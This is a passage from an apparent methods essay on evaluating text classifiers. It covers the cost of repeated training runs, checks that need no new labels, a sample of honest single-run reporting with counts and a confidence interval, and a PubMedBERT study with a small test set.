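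The objection is much weaker for a small classifier. With 20 epochs per run, the whole plan takes 25,000 updates. Fine-tuning the same model for three epochs on the 67,000 sentences of SST-2 takes about 12,600, so the 25 runs need about as many updates as two ordinary runs on a dataset researchers have used routinely since BERT appeared. For a language model with 30 billion weights, the group may be able to do only three runs, in which case it should avoid claims about reliability.

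A shortage of labels is often the harder limit, especially when only doctors or lawyers can supply them. But several of the most useful checks need no new labels. Researchers can group the messages by customer, hold out the newest ones and remove copies using the texts they have already labelled. If another team has published a labelled corpus for the same task, they can test on it without further training.

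A group that can do none of this can still report its single run honestly by giving the counts, an interval and a claim no wider than the test. For the complaint classifier, that could read:

> One trained classifier correctly labelled 188 of 200 messages (94 per cent, 95 per cent interval 89.8 to 96.5) chosen at random from 1,000 sent by one company. It found 36 of the 40 complaints and wrongly flagged 8 other messages as complaints. We trained it once and did not test it on messages from other sources.

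*Recent Trends in Metabolomics by NMR Spectroscopy* reports fine-tuning PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, on part of a set of 825 articles and testing it on 125. It gives results for each of the six classes and describes them as a sign of the general trend rather than a definitive estimate. That caution is justified, because with 125 texts even an accuracy of 90 per cent would have a confidence interval almost 11 points wide.
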